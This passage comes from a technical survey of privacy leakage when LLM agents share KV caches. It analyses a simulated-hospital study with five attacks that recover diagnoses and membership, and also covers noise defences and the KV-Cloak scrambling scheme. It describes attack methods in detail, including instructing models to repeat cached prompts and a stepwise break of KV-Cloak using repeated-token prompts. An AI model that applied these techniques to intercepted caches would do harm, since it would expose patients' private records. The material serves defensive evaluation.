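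An evaluator can count diseases but doesn't know the true probability of every possible patient file, so they have to estimate it with a model, and any errors in that model will raise the apparent leakage. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, analyze the same subtraction of one modelled loss from another and point out that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

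They also prove that no other method can avoid the problem without making assumptions about the data. If a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from $N$ examples, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for any distribution, then it will almost never exceed $2\ln N + 5$ nats. This limit doesn't matter for a disease label, which holds at most 5.46 nats, because 50 examples already allow a bound of 12.8. But for text, certifying 100 nats, the capacity of about eight Qwen3-4B tokens, would take about $4 \times 10^{20}$ examples.

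McAllester and Stratos still recommend the subtraction as an estimate, because in their experiments it gave more realistic values than the usual bounds. A practical solution for privacy tests is to use secrets with known frequencies, such as randomly assigned account numbers or diagnoses in synthetic files.

### Averages that hide individuals

Suppose a message reveals the disease of 10 patients in every 1,000 and nothing about the other 990. The average gain is 0.055 nats and the normalised gap is 0.01. Both values look good because they are averaged over all 1,000 patients, even though the message discloses the disease of 10 of them.

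*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) describes a deliberately absurd defence for a model trained on private records. The defence reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anyone else. The usual tests measure the share of people an attacker can identify across the whole dataset, so the defence passes even though that person has no privacy, and its score improves as the dataset grows.

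They then re-examined five real defences for image classifiers, using attacks adapted to each defence and aimed at the most vulnerable records. They found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had. To make this practical, they planted canaries, which are records made to resemble the most exposed ones, and measured leakage on those alone. A hospital could plant records of fictional patients with rare diseases and unusual names.

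Asif and colleagues' normalised gap averages over agents as well as patients, so if one of five agents exposes its entire private input and the others expose nothing, the reported figure is 0.2. Similarly, if a patient's file holds 1,000 nats and the message reveals only the diagnosis, the gap for the whole file is about 0.005, although the diagnosis may be all the patient wanted to hide. It is therefore worth measuring the most sensitive fields separately and publishing the spread of individual results along with the mean.

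### Information that an attacker can use

An encrypted message contains everything about its contents in the sense of mutual information, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is noise. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from this example and build the limits of the observer into the definition. The evaluator first chooses a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a certain size. The usable information is

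$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(M \to s) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](s)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[M](s)\right],$$

where $\varnothing$ is a blank input and "inf" stands for the lowest loss that any method in the set can reach. This is the same subtraction as before, and Asif and colleagues' gap is in effect an estimate of it for decoders like theirs. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the result is ordinary mutual information. The set must include methods that ignore the message, so usable information can't be negative, even though a badly trained attacker's gap can.

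Processing a message can't increase ordinary mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as decryption does. A linear classifier may recover little from a deep layer's attention keys, even when an observer who can match tokens using the model's weights could recover the text. An evaluator who excludes running the model from $\mathcal{V}$ will therefore find much less leakage than a real attacker would.

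A reconstruction test reports how one trained attacker performed. Usable information covers every method in the set, including better ones that training failed to find, and Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error when someone estimates it from data. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the estimate from $N$ examples is off by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

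$\mathfrak{R}_N$ grows with the complexity of the set, and $B$ limits how extreme the log probabilities can be. The guarantee is loose for small samples. With $B = 10$, 90% confidence and 401 examples (the size of the hospital study's test set), the second term alone is 2.4 nats, nearly half of the 5.46 nats at stake. With 40,000 examples, it falls to 0.24 nats. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who use a method outside the set.

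### Limits that hold for every attacker

Some measures need no attacker because they are calculated directly from the probabilities with which the sender transmits each message. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents two families of these measures side by side, quantitative information flow and local differential privacy.

Quantitative information flow starts with an observer who gets one guess. If $\pi_s$ is the probability of secret $s$, and $C_{s,m}$ is the probability that the sender transmits message $m$ when the secret is $s$, the chances of guessing correctly before and after seeing the message are

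$$V(\pi) = \max_s \pi_s, \qquad V(\pi, C) = \sum_m \max_s \pi_s\, C_{s,m}.$$

The leakage is the ratio of the second to the first. Its largest possible value, the Bayes capacity, is $\sum_m \max_s C_{s,m}$. This caps the increase in an observer's expected success for any prior and any goal, whether the observer wants to know the exact disease or only whether it is hereditary. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) starts from an observer who wants to guess some unknown function of the secret. Its measure, maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the Bayes capacity when there are finitely many secrets and messages.

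This is an advantage over a reconstruction test, which covers only the secret the evaluator thought to test. A deterministic sender has a Bayes capacity equal to the number of different messages it can send. If the records agent can send only "no ibuprofen" or "ibuprofen is fine", its message can at most double anyone's chance of guessing anything about Ana, and an evaluator can establish this without running an attack. A raw cache has as many possible values as there are prompts, so the same calculation gives no useful limit.

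Local differential privacy is stricter. A sender satisfies it with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every pair of possible secrets $s$ and $s'$ and every message $m$,

$$\Pr[m \mid s] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[m \mid s'].$$

No message may be much more likely under one secret than under another. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less any message can reveal.

These measures can rank the same senders differently. The table compares three ways of sending information about a disease, which is one of 235 equally common diseases. Without a message, the observer has a 0.43% chance of naming the disease.

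| What the sender transmits | Mutual information | Chance of naming the disease | Bayes capacity | Smallest $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The disease in 1% of cases, otherwise a blank | 0.055 nats | 1.42% | 3.34 | No finite value |
| Whether the disease is on a fixed list of 117 | 0.69 nats | 0.85% | 2 | No finite value |
| A random disease, with the true one $e$ times as likely as each other | 0.004 nats | 1.15% | 2.70 | 1 |

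The list leaks by far the most as measured by mutual information, but the sender that occasionally reveals everything leaks more as measured by the chance of a correct guess. Only the third sender satisfies differential privacy, because each of the others has a message that rules out some diseases.

*Bayes Security* (2020) describes a measure that compares the observer's chances of being wrong with and without the message, which gives different results from comparing the chances of being right. The first sender more than triples the chance of a correct guess but lowers the chance of a wrong one only from 99.6% to 98.6%. A message that raises an observer's accuracy from 90% to 99% increases the chance of a correct guess by only a tenth of its original value but cuts the chance of a wrong one tenfold.

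Differential privacy gives each patient a guarantee that doesn't depend on averages. It holds for every message, whatever the attacker already knows and however much computing power they have, so better attacks can't weaken it. Gonze and colleagues note that $e^{\varepsilon}$ is also an upper bound on the other leakage ratios, including the Bayes capacity. They also compare senders directly, because two senders with the same $\varepsilon$ can leak quite different amounts. If someone can compute message A from message B without knowing the secret, A can't leak more than B to any attacker. Sending 12 layers of a cache therefore can't leak more than sending all 36, although this rule doesn't give the size of any difference.

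The guarantee has to cover all the messages together. In the four-drug example, the list and the position each satisfy $\varepsilon = 0$ alone, but the pair has no finite $\varepsilon$ because both depend on the same random order. Guarantees for separate messages add up only if each message has its own independent randomness.

Differential privacy also limits reconstruction. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves this for models trained on private data: the best attack can't succeed much more often than the best attack that ignores the model. This is a theoretical counterpart of the no-transmission control. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) identifies a weakness in such limits: they depend on how common the most common record is. If 10% of patients share one disease, then $\varepsilon = 1$ limits the attacker's overall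 success to 27%. That doesn't rule out an attack that recovers only rare diseases and succeeds for 5% of patients. The newer bounds instead use the specific attack's prior chance of success.

An unaltered cache can't satisfy differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$, because the model adds no randomness and two different files give two different caches. The sender has to add noise, which also makes the message less useful. In the table, the private sender names the true disease only 1.15% of the time. To name it half the time with the same method, it would need an $\varepsilon$ of 5.46, and seeing the message would then raise an observer's chance of guessing the disease from 0.43% to 50%.

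## Scores, controls and attacks in the hospital study

A sender that adds no noise can't offer differential privacy, so the practical way to estimate what its messages leak is to attack them and count the successes. Wang and colleagues did this for messages between simulated hospitals, using five attacks. As a no-transmission control, they also ran each attack with the same side information but no message. Several of their scores are easy to misread, and the controls change how much protection the results seem to show.

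### The hospitals and their messages

The hospitals' records come from three public collections of rare-disease cases. Wang and colleagues removed duplicates and dropped every disease with fewer than ten cases, which left 8,022 cases of 235 diseases. Each case includes a disease, identified by its number in the OMIM catalogue of genetic disorders, and about ten signs and symptoms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary. The researchers divided the cases into five hospital databases of 1,444 each, 401 cases that serve as new patients in the tests, and 401 for tuning.

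The system sends each new patient's symptoms to three hospitals. Each hospital's agent retrieves a similar old case. Its prompt gives that case's disease and symptoms, which are the private part, followed by the new patient's symptoms.

In the attacks that involve training, the observer knows the wording of the prompt and the search method as well as the models' weights, and has similar cases to practise on.

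The hospitals can send three different objects:

| Message | Positions sent | Size on Qwen3-4B | Size on Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cache | The whole prompt | 23.95 MB | 21.10 MB |
| LatentMAS cache | The whole prompt and 2 latent steps | 24.24 MB | 21.33 MB |
| Distilled block | 34, whatever the length of the prompt | 5.01 MB | 3.90 MB |

A small trained network makes the distilled block by having the model generate 32 latent positions after the prompt. The hospital sends these without the prompt's own positions. Two more positions mark the start and end of the block. The model computes the markers' keys and values with the private prompt in its context, so they can carry private information too. Wang and colleagues treat the markers in their main text as shared constants that a hospital doesn't need to send, but correct this in their appendix. The trained attacks received all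 34 positions.

The block has room for the whole prompt many times over, so its small size does not make it safe. Only an attack can give an idea of how much of the prompt it contains.

### Scores for recovered text

Token F1 measures how many tokens a reconstruction shares with the original. If $P$ is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that also appear in the original, and $R$ is the share of the original's tokens that also appear in the reconstruction, then

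$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the original is "Ana Ruiz takes lithium" and each word is one token, the reconstruction "She is on lithium" scores only 0.25 even though it reveals the drug, while "Ana Ruiz takes ibuprofen" scores 0.75 with the wrong drug.

The score also depends on which text the evaluator chooses as the original. On raw caches from Qwen3-4B, the simplest attack's output contained practically every disease name and symptom from the old cases, but its token F1 was only 0.60. The score was probably low because the attacker asks the model for only the old case, while Wang and colleagues compared the output with the whole prompt, including the instructions and the new patient's symptoms. A perfect copy of 43% of the prompt would have $P = 1$ and $R = 0.43$, which gives an F1 of 0.60.

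BERTScore compares the meaning of two texts using a separate language model, here RoBERTa-large. The model computes a vector for each token in both texts, and the score averages each token's similarity to its closest match in the other text. Replacing "doctor" with "physician" in a reconstruction therefore lowers the score very little.

But these vectors are fairly similar even when the texts are unrelated. Wang and colleagues put the score for random pairs of clinical sentences at about 0.85. The same problem occurs with everyday text. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' answers to Reddit questions with the replies people had posted. Raw scores ran from 85.3% to 86.6%, only one to three points higher than for replies paired with answers to other questions.

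The original paper, *BERTScore* (2019), proposes a correction. It takes the average score $b$ of a million random sentence pairs and rescales every other score against it:

$$\text{rescaled} = \frac{\text{raw} - b}{1 - b}.$$

After rescaling, random text scores about 0 and a perfect copy still scores 1. The published results for the hospital study imply a $b$ of about 0.83, slightly below the 0.85 given in the text. On Qwen3-4B, the raw cache scored 0.93, or 0.593 after rescaling, and the distilled block scored 0.81, or −0.125. The distilled block's rescaled score is no better than that of random text, so it would be wrong to conclude from the raw scores that distillation reduced leakage by only 13%, or that the attack recovered 81% of the file.

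Rescaling can also make a leak look smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues take the negative scores as a sign that the block contains little recoverable information about the case, because the reconstructions were less like the original than random text is. But the same attack with no message also scored below zero, at about −0.3 rescaled (0.78 raw). Compared with that control, the block raised the raw score by 0.03 on Qwen3-4B, roughly a fifth of the 0.15 that the raw cache added. On Llama-3.2-3B, the block and the control both had a raw score of 0.78.

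A baseline of random web sentences also doesn't control for the wording that all the hospital's prompts share. Krishnappa and colleagues kept length and style constant by reusing real answers and changing only which question each was paired with. A hospital could similarly score each reconstruction against another patient's prompt.

Rescaled and raw scores are not comparable across studies either. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, failed attacks usually scored below 0.1, so their scores were almost certainly rescaled. Their average of 0.58 for the instruction to repeat the prompt should therefore be compared with the rescaled 0.593 here, not the raw 0.93.

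### Scores for facts and membership

The study uses other scores for single facts, because someone could learn whether Ana Ruiz takes lithium without an accurate copy of her file.

| Score | Secret | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Disease recall | The disease in the old case | The disease's name appears somewhere in the text the attack produces |
| Exact match | The disease in the old case | The attacker's one answer is the right OMIM number |
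| True positives at 1% false positives | Whether a hospital's database holds a particular case | The attacker flags a case the hospital holds, using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of cases it does not hold |

Disease recall and exact match can differ for the same message. An attack that listed ten diseases would get a full recall score if one was correct, while exact match allows only one answer.

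The membership score is measured at a fixed false-positive rate because average accuracy can fail to reveal an attack that is right about a few people and guesses about the rest. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for this kind of score at much lower rates, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At 0.1%, one well-known attack on trained models identified no members.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) points out that how much a flagged name reveals also depends on how rare members are among the candidates. Suppose an attack detects 17% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If half of the candidates are members, 94% of the people it flags are in the database, but if only one candidate in a hundred is a member, that share falls to 15%.

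### Language models as judges

Exact-match scores miss some correct reconstructions. For example, a reconstruction that mentions "brittle bone disease" reveals a diagnosis of osteogenesis imperfecta, but a search for the official name won't find it. Asif and colleagues therefore use a language model to check whether each reconstruction means the same as the true private input. Their attack success rate is the share of reconstructions that the model classifies as equivalent.

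That rate depends on the judge's accuracy, and their definition gives no error rate for the judge. They cite Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, as the basis for the method. In that study, 13 language models and 677 people rated how private 250 texts were, on a scale from 1 to 5. People agreed poorly with one another, and the models came close to the average human rating, but this doesn't establish that a model can tell a correct reconstruction from a wrong one.

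Other studies tested judges on tasks closer to this one, and most of the results are encouraging. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.5% of 157 private attributes that an agent might have leaked. In *PrivacyBench* (2025), a judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations, though the judge sometimes counted a partial disclosure as a full leak. For disease names, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) compared GPT-4o's marking of the top diagnosis with that of two clinicians. Agreement was 0.95 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, at least as good as the 0.89 between the clinicians.

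The judge in the hospital study seems to have been more lenient. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3-30B to mark diagnoses, though not to measure leakage. In one side experiment with a crude compressor, the host named the right disease in 3% of cases by exact match, but the judge accepted 31% of its answers. If exact match was right, the judge accepted 29% of the wrong answers. Some of these may have been synonyms for the right disease, but a system that bad is unlikely to have given a correct synonym in more than a quarter of cases.

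The judge also belongs to the same family as one of the models it was marking. Models can favour text like their own, so *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (2026) rules out this overlap in its own tests and reports exact matches separately. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that taking a majority vote among several judges adds little when they make the same mistakes.

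An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge accepts correct reconstructions with probability $q_1$, and it rejects wrong ones with probability $q_0$. The rate it reports will be, on average,

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, with the error rates estimated from human-labelled examples. With $q_1 = 0.95$ and $q_0 = 0.90$, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time appears to succeed 14% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time appears to succeed 91% of the time. The judge's errors therefore make a good defence look worse and a raw cache look slightly safer. In one of their examples, which used a less accurate judge, narrowing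 the uncertainty to ten percentage points took about 200 labelled cases.

### The five attacks

Wang and colleagues arrange their attacks by what the attacker can do. The first two need no training.

1. Prompt reconstruction tells a model loaded with the message to repeat the hospital's case word for word, much as Luo and colleagues did with stolen caches.
2. Template-aware extraction does the same but gives the model the wording of the prompt and asks it to fill in the disease and symptoms.
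3. The attribute probe is a trained network that reads the message along with the new patient's symptoms and picks the old case's disease from the OMIM list.
4. The inversion decoder reads the same material and writes out the old case as an OMIM number and a list of symptoms. Its target leaves out the shared wording and the new patient's symptoms, so it can't score points by copying them.
5. Membership inference receives the message, a candidate case and the name of a hospital, and decides whether the hospital's database holds that case.

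The membership test is well designed. Each candidate case appears twice, once with the hospital that holds it and once with the other hospital whose search ranks it highest. Because the case is the same both times, the attacker can't succeed just by learning which cases look typical.

The researchers trained a separate attacker for every model, message type and attack, each with three random starting points, and averaged the results.

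| Attack and score | Model | No message | Raw cache | LatentMAS | Distilled block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt reconstruction, token F1 | Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Template-aware extraction, disease recall | Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Attribute probe, exact match | Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
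| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Inversion decoder, exact match | Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Membership, true positives at 1% false positives | Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.03 |

Raw caches gave no protection in this study. The distilled block leaked much less under every attack, but how much it leaked depended heavily on the attack. On Qwen3-4B, telling the model to repeat the case revealed the disease in 2% of distilled blocks. Giving the model the template as well raised that to 20%, and the trained decoder recovered the disease from 40%.

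Knowing the template didn't always help the attacker. Wang and colleagues call the template-aware attack the stronger of the two that need no training, and it did work better against the distilled block. Against raw Qwen3-4B caches, however, it revealed the disease 89% of the time, while the plain instruction revealed it every time. The fairest comparison uses the best attack found for each message.

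### Subtracting what the attacker could guess

On Qwen3-4B, the decoder named the disease in 97% of old cases from the raw cache and 40% from the distilled block. Wang and colleagues report this as a 59% reduction, since $(0.97 - 0.40)/0.97 = 0.59$. But the decoder was right 27% of the time with no message, by guessing from the new patient's symptoms, and no change to the message can remove that 27%. Subtracting it from both figures gives

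$$\frac{0.40 - 0.27}{0.97 - 0.27} = \frac{0.13}{0.70} \approx 0.19.$$

Out of 100 old cases, the decoder can name 70 more diseases from the raw cache than it could have guessed, and 13 more from the block. Distillation therefore removed about 81% of the leakage above the control, leaving about 19%. The same calculation for Llama-3.2-3B leaves 15%.

In this case the published percentage makes the block look worse than it is, because by that formula even a block containing no information would have achieved a reduction of only 72%. The decoder's results for symptoms show this more clearly. On Qwen3-4B, it recovered symptoms with an F1 of 0.90 from the raw cache, 0.22 from the block and 0.21 without either. The published reduction is 76%, and the maximum possible was 77%.

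The block therefore revealed almost nothing to this decoder about the old patient's symptoms, but it did reveal some of the diagnoses. A plausible explanation is that the researchers trained the block to help the host name the new patient's disease, and the old patient's disease is the best clue to the new one. The attribute probe recovered some symptoms from the block (0.14, against 0.05 for its control), though fewer than the decoder could guess without a message.

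Comparing the gains can also reduce the effect of errors made by a language-model judge. If the judge's error rates are the same in all three conditions, its errors multiply each gain by the same factor, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which cancels when one gain is divided by the other. A judge as lenient as the one above would inflate the 27% and the 40% but leave the 19% roughly unchanged.

For membership, the control is close to zero, so subtracting it changes little. Distillation cut detection on Qwen3-4B by 83%, from 0.99 to 0.17. But guessing would detect only 1% of members at the threshold used, so 0.17 is still 17 times chance. If a psychiatric clinic sent such blocks, an observer could identify about one in six of the patients tested, with few false alarms. On Llama-3.2-3B, the detection rate after distillation is three times chance.

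A weak control can make an attack seem to reveal leakage. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares attacks on trained models with filling in the missing fact from whatever else the attacker knows. Many of the attacks did worse than always guessing the most common value. In the hospital study, the probe's control was right 17% of the time and the decoder's 27%, although both controls had the same information. The probe was right 23% of the time from the Qwen3-4B block, which looks like leakage only when compared with the weaker control.

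An observer with its own collection of cases might do better by looking up the most similar one and guessing its disease. That would raise the 27%, and perhaps the 40% as well, so the remaining share could rise or fall. If each of the 401 test cases counts once, the sampling error on a rate of 0.40 is about five percentage points in each direction. The difference between 0.40 on Qwen3-4B and 0.38 on Llama-3.2-3B is within that error.

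### Why LatentMAS can score worse than a raw cache

Zou and colleagues designed LatentMAS messages to contain the raw cache plus whatever the model computes from it in its latent steps. Wang and colleagues found that LatentMAS's leakage above the control was between 83% and 123% of the raw cache's, depending on the model and the attack.

The 123% comes from token F1 on Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The increase is weak evidence of extra harm because the same attack already recovered 99% of the disease names and all the symptoms from the raw cache. The higher score therefore probably reflects a fuller copy of the instructions and the new patient's symptoms, which the observer knew anyway. Better evidence comes from MediPhi, the study's medical model, on which LatentMAS raised membership detection from 0.79 to 0.94 and the probe's exact matches from 0.55 to 0.62.

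The model derives the extra positions from the raw cache, so they can't add information about the prompt, but they can make that information easier for a particular attacker to use. The lower LatentMAS scores likewise reflect less successful attacks rather than safer messages. Membership detection on Llama-3.2-3B fell from 1.00 to 0.83, but an observer could delete the two extra positions and attack the rest.

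### How far the results reach

The records are public, curated and short. They contain no names, addresses or doctors' notes, so the results don't show whether a distilled block would carry Ana Ruiz's address. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 rewrite the cases as clinical prose, but they used that version to test diagnosis and measured leakage on the lists of symptoms. They acknowledge that real notes are messier and that dividing a pool of cases doesn't reproduce the differences in patients and coding habits between real hospitals.

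All three models are small, with 3.2 to 4 billion parameters. The trained attacks covered only hospitals that share a backbone, not the version of the system that converts blocks between different models. Each attack also used only one hospital's message at a time. Three hospitals will often find similar cases with the same disease, so an observer who combined their messages might identify it more often.

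The biggest gap is in the attacks. Aerni and colleagues warn that a test of a defence is misleading unless the attacker knows exactly how the defence works and adapts to it. None of the five attacks recomputes a message from a guess, which was the most accurate way to invert ordinary caches. To test whether a hospital holds a particular case, an observer could write the prompt the hospital would have used, run it through the model and the distilling network, and compare the result with the intercepted block. The process is deterministic, so the right case should match almost exactly. The observer would need the distilling network, but Wang and colleagues suggest distributing it to hospitals, and a leaked copy would be enough. The 0.17 may be far below what such an observer could achieve.

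### Measuring leakage in practice

For a hospital that wants to test its own agents, the study supports the following steps.

1. Decide what the secret is and what the observer already knows. Give the attacker everything the sender transmits, including any markers.
2. Match the score to the secret. Use exact match for a diagnosis or an address. If the secret is a passage of text, compare the reconstruction with the private passage alone, and use another patient's passage as the baseline.
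3. Run several attacks, including one trained on the messages under test and one that recomputes messages from guesses. Keep the best result for each type of message.
4. Run every attack again without the message, with the same side information and as much training. If a simpler guess does better than this control, use the guess.
5. Publish the results for the raw cache, the protected message and the control together, with their sampling errors and the share of the gain that remains.
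6. For membership, set a low false-positive rate and work out how many flagged patients would be real members at a realistic base rate.
7. If a language model does the scoring, choose one from a different family than the agents and have people check a sample of its decisions.

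## Hiding the input with noise, scrambling and learned filters

Before a hospital's agents share a cache, the hospital can add random noise to it, scramble its numbers with a secret key, or pass it through a filter trained to remove private details and keep what the receiver needs. Noise and filters could in principle limit what the desk agent itself learns about Ana Ruiz. Scrambling protects her file only from outsiders, because the desk agent needs the key to use the cache.

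### Adding noise

The standard way to get a differential-privacy guarantee for a vector is the Gaussian mechanism. The sender shortens any vector longer than a limit $C$, so that replacing one patient's file with another can move the vector by at most $2C$. It then adds an independent, normally distributed random number to each entry. For $\varepsilon$ below 1, a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{2C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

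is enough to ensure that, for any two secrets $s$ and $s'$ and any set $E$ of messages,

$$\Pr[m \in E \mid s] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[m \in E \mid s'] + \delta .$$

This is slightly weaker than pure differential privacy, because it allows a small extra probability $\delta$.

The noise required to protect a cache would make it useless to any receiver. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon$ close to 1, $\sigma$ is about $9.7\,C$. The keys for one token in one layer of Qwen3-4B contain 1,024 numbers, so the noise would be about 310 times as long as the longest vector it has to hide. Researchers therefore test much smaller amounts of noise, which provide no meaningful privacy guarantee.

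Luo and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $10^8$, because at $10^7$ the model's accuracy was near zero. An $\varepsilon$ of $10^8$ allows a message to be up to $e^{10^8}$ times as likely under one prompt as under another, a ratio with 43 million digits. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, without and with the noise. The last column gives the BERTScore of the improved matching attack on the noisy last layer.

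| Model | MMLU | SQuAD | Text recovered despite the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4% → 1.6% | 64.6% → 0% | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% → 26.2% | 45.7% → 25.8% | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 58.4% → 10.8% | 56.8% → 0.1% | 0.824 |

On LLaMA-7B, the noise made the model useless and left the prompt almost fully recoverable from the last layer. It did stop the attack that tells the model to repeat its context, lowering the attack's score from 0.765 to 0.085, but that attack relies on the model that the noise had disabled. Some of the damage may have come from the shortening step, since Luo and colleagues set $C$ at the median length, which shortens half of all vectors.

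Matching tolerates noise because the observer only has to decide which candidate token is nearest. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the true vector, $\mathbf{c}$ the vector for a wrong token, $D$ the distance between them and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ the noise. The wrong token looks nearer only if

$$D^2 + 2(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{c})\cdot\boldsymbol{\xi} < 0,$$

which has probability $\Phi(-D/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If $\sigma$ is a quarter of $D$, that probability is 2.3%, even though noise spread over 1,024 entries is about eight times as long as $D$. Only the part of the noise that points from the right token towards the wrong one matters, and an observer with several layers can combine the evidence from all of them. The receiver's model, on the other hand, has to compute with all the noise.

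*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) shows the same pattern in LLaMA-2-7B and measures the damage to the model as perplexity. A perplexity of 75 means the model's uncertainty about the next token is the same as in a choice among 75 equally likely tokens.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Attack accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 83.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.2 | 79.3% | 75.2 |
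| 0.5 | 31.5% | 2,958 |
| 1.0 | 2.0% | 6,961 |

At the point where perplexity had quadrupled, the attack had lost less than five percentage points.

Dong and colleagues tested a trained decoder against several kinds of disturbance, using mental-health prompts and the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. They measured usefulness on MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%.

- **Rounding the model's weights** to 8 or 4 bits made almost no difference to the attack.
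- **Deleting random entries** of the hidden states brought the model close to guessing once 70% were gone. The reconstructions still had a similarity score above 70 out of 100.
- **Noise on the input embeddings** with a standard deviation of 0.01 pushed MMLU below 40% and barely affected the attack. At 0.05 the attack failed, but so did the model.
- **Laplace noise on the hidden states** at $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ cost the model a little accuracy and the attack nothing. (Laplace noise has heavier tails than Gaussian noise and can give pure differential privacy.)

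An attacker who reaches a similarity score of about 70 recovers the topic but only some of the wording. In the same study, attacks on imitation models reached a similarity of 72 with a token F1 of only 43. Dong and colleagues also found that their optimization attack failed at every level of Laplace noise they tried, including the lowest. Noise therefore stops some attacks, but not the best ones. Thomas and colleagues report that token matching stays effective against various noise-based defences.

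Enough noise would protect Ana from everyone, including the desk agent, since nobody can subtract random numbers they don't know. But in all these tests, the amount of noise needed to stop the strongest attack also kept the model from working.

### Scrambling with a secret key

Luo and colleagues designed their own defence, KV-Cloak, for a different situation, in which a service runs its model inside a protected area of the hardware but stores the large caches in ordinary memory, where the company operating the machines can read them. KV-Cloak scrambles the caches before they leave the protected area and unscrambles them when they return.

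The software divides each attention head's cache into blocks of, typically, 16 positions. If $K$ is the table of keys in one block, with a row for each position, the stored version is

$$K' = S\,P\,(K + A)\,M .$$

- $S$ and $M$ are secret matrices that mix the rows and the columns.
- $P$ shuffles the rows, with a new random order for every block.
- $A$ is a secret mask containing unusually large numbers, which let the legitimate software work out how $P$ shuffled the rows.

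To read a block, the software reverses $S$ and $M$, finds the large numbers and subtracts the mask. It doesn't have to put the rows back in order. Attention gives the same result because each key's rotation encodes its position and the software shuffles the values in the same order as the keys.

Because the scrambling is reversible, the model's MMLU accuracy did not change. None of Luo and colleagues' attacks recovered text that matched the input better than random text would. KV-Cloak took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte, while AES, the standard encryption method, took 3,021. That difference matters to a service with thousands of users, but much less to the hospital, whose average message is 24 MB. At those speeds, a message that size would take 0.4 milliseconds to scramble or 72 to encrypt, and sending it over a one-gigabit link would take 190 milliseconds either way.

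The argument that KV-Cloak is secure relies on the number of ways to shuffle a block. Sixteen rows can be ordered in $16!$ ways, about 21 trillion. Including the work for each order, Luo and colleagues' formula gives roughly $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations to find the secrets. They call this infeasible, but it is far fewer than the $10^{38}$ or more possible keys that an attacker typically faces with encryption.

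### How repeated words undo the shuffle

Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, showed that an attacker doesn't need to try all those orders. The attack uses the fact that shuffling the words "Ana takes lithium daily" can give 24 different results, while shuffling "the the the the" always gives the same one.

1. The attacker sends the service a prompt that repeats one token many times, and reads the scrambled cache it produces.
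2. First-layer values depend only on the token, so all 16 rows in a block are identical. Shuffling them changes nothing except the position of the mask, which leaves 16 possible results instead of 21 trillion.
3. Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated rows. If $C_i$ is the result with the mask in position $i$, $\mathbf{s}_i$ is a column of $S$ and $\mathbf{a}$ is the mask's one nonzero row, then

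$$C_i - C_j = (\mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{s}_j)\,\mathbf{a}^{\top}.$$

4. From these differences the attacker works out $S$ and $\mathbf{a}$. The known value of the repeated token then gives $M$.
5. The attacker unscrambles other people's blocks and looks up each row in a table of first-layer values.

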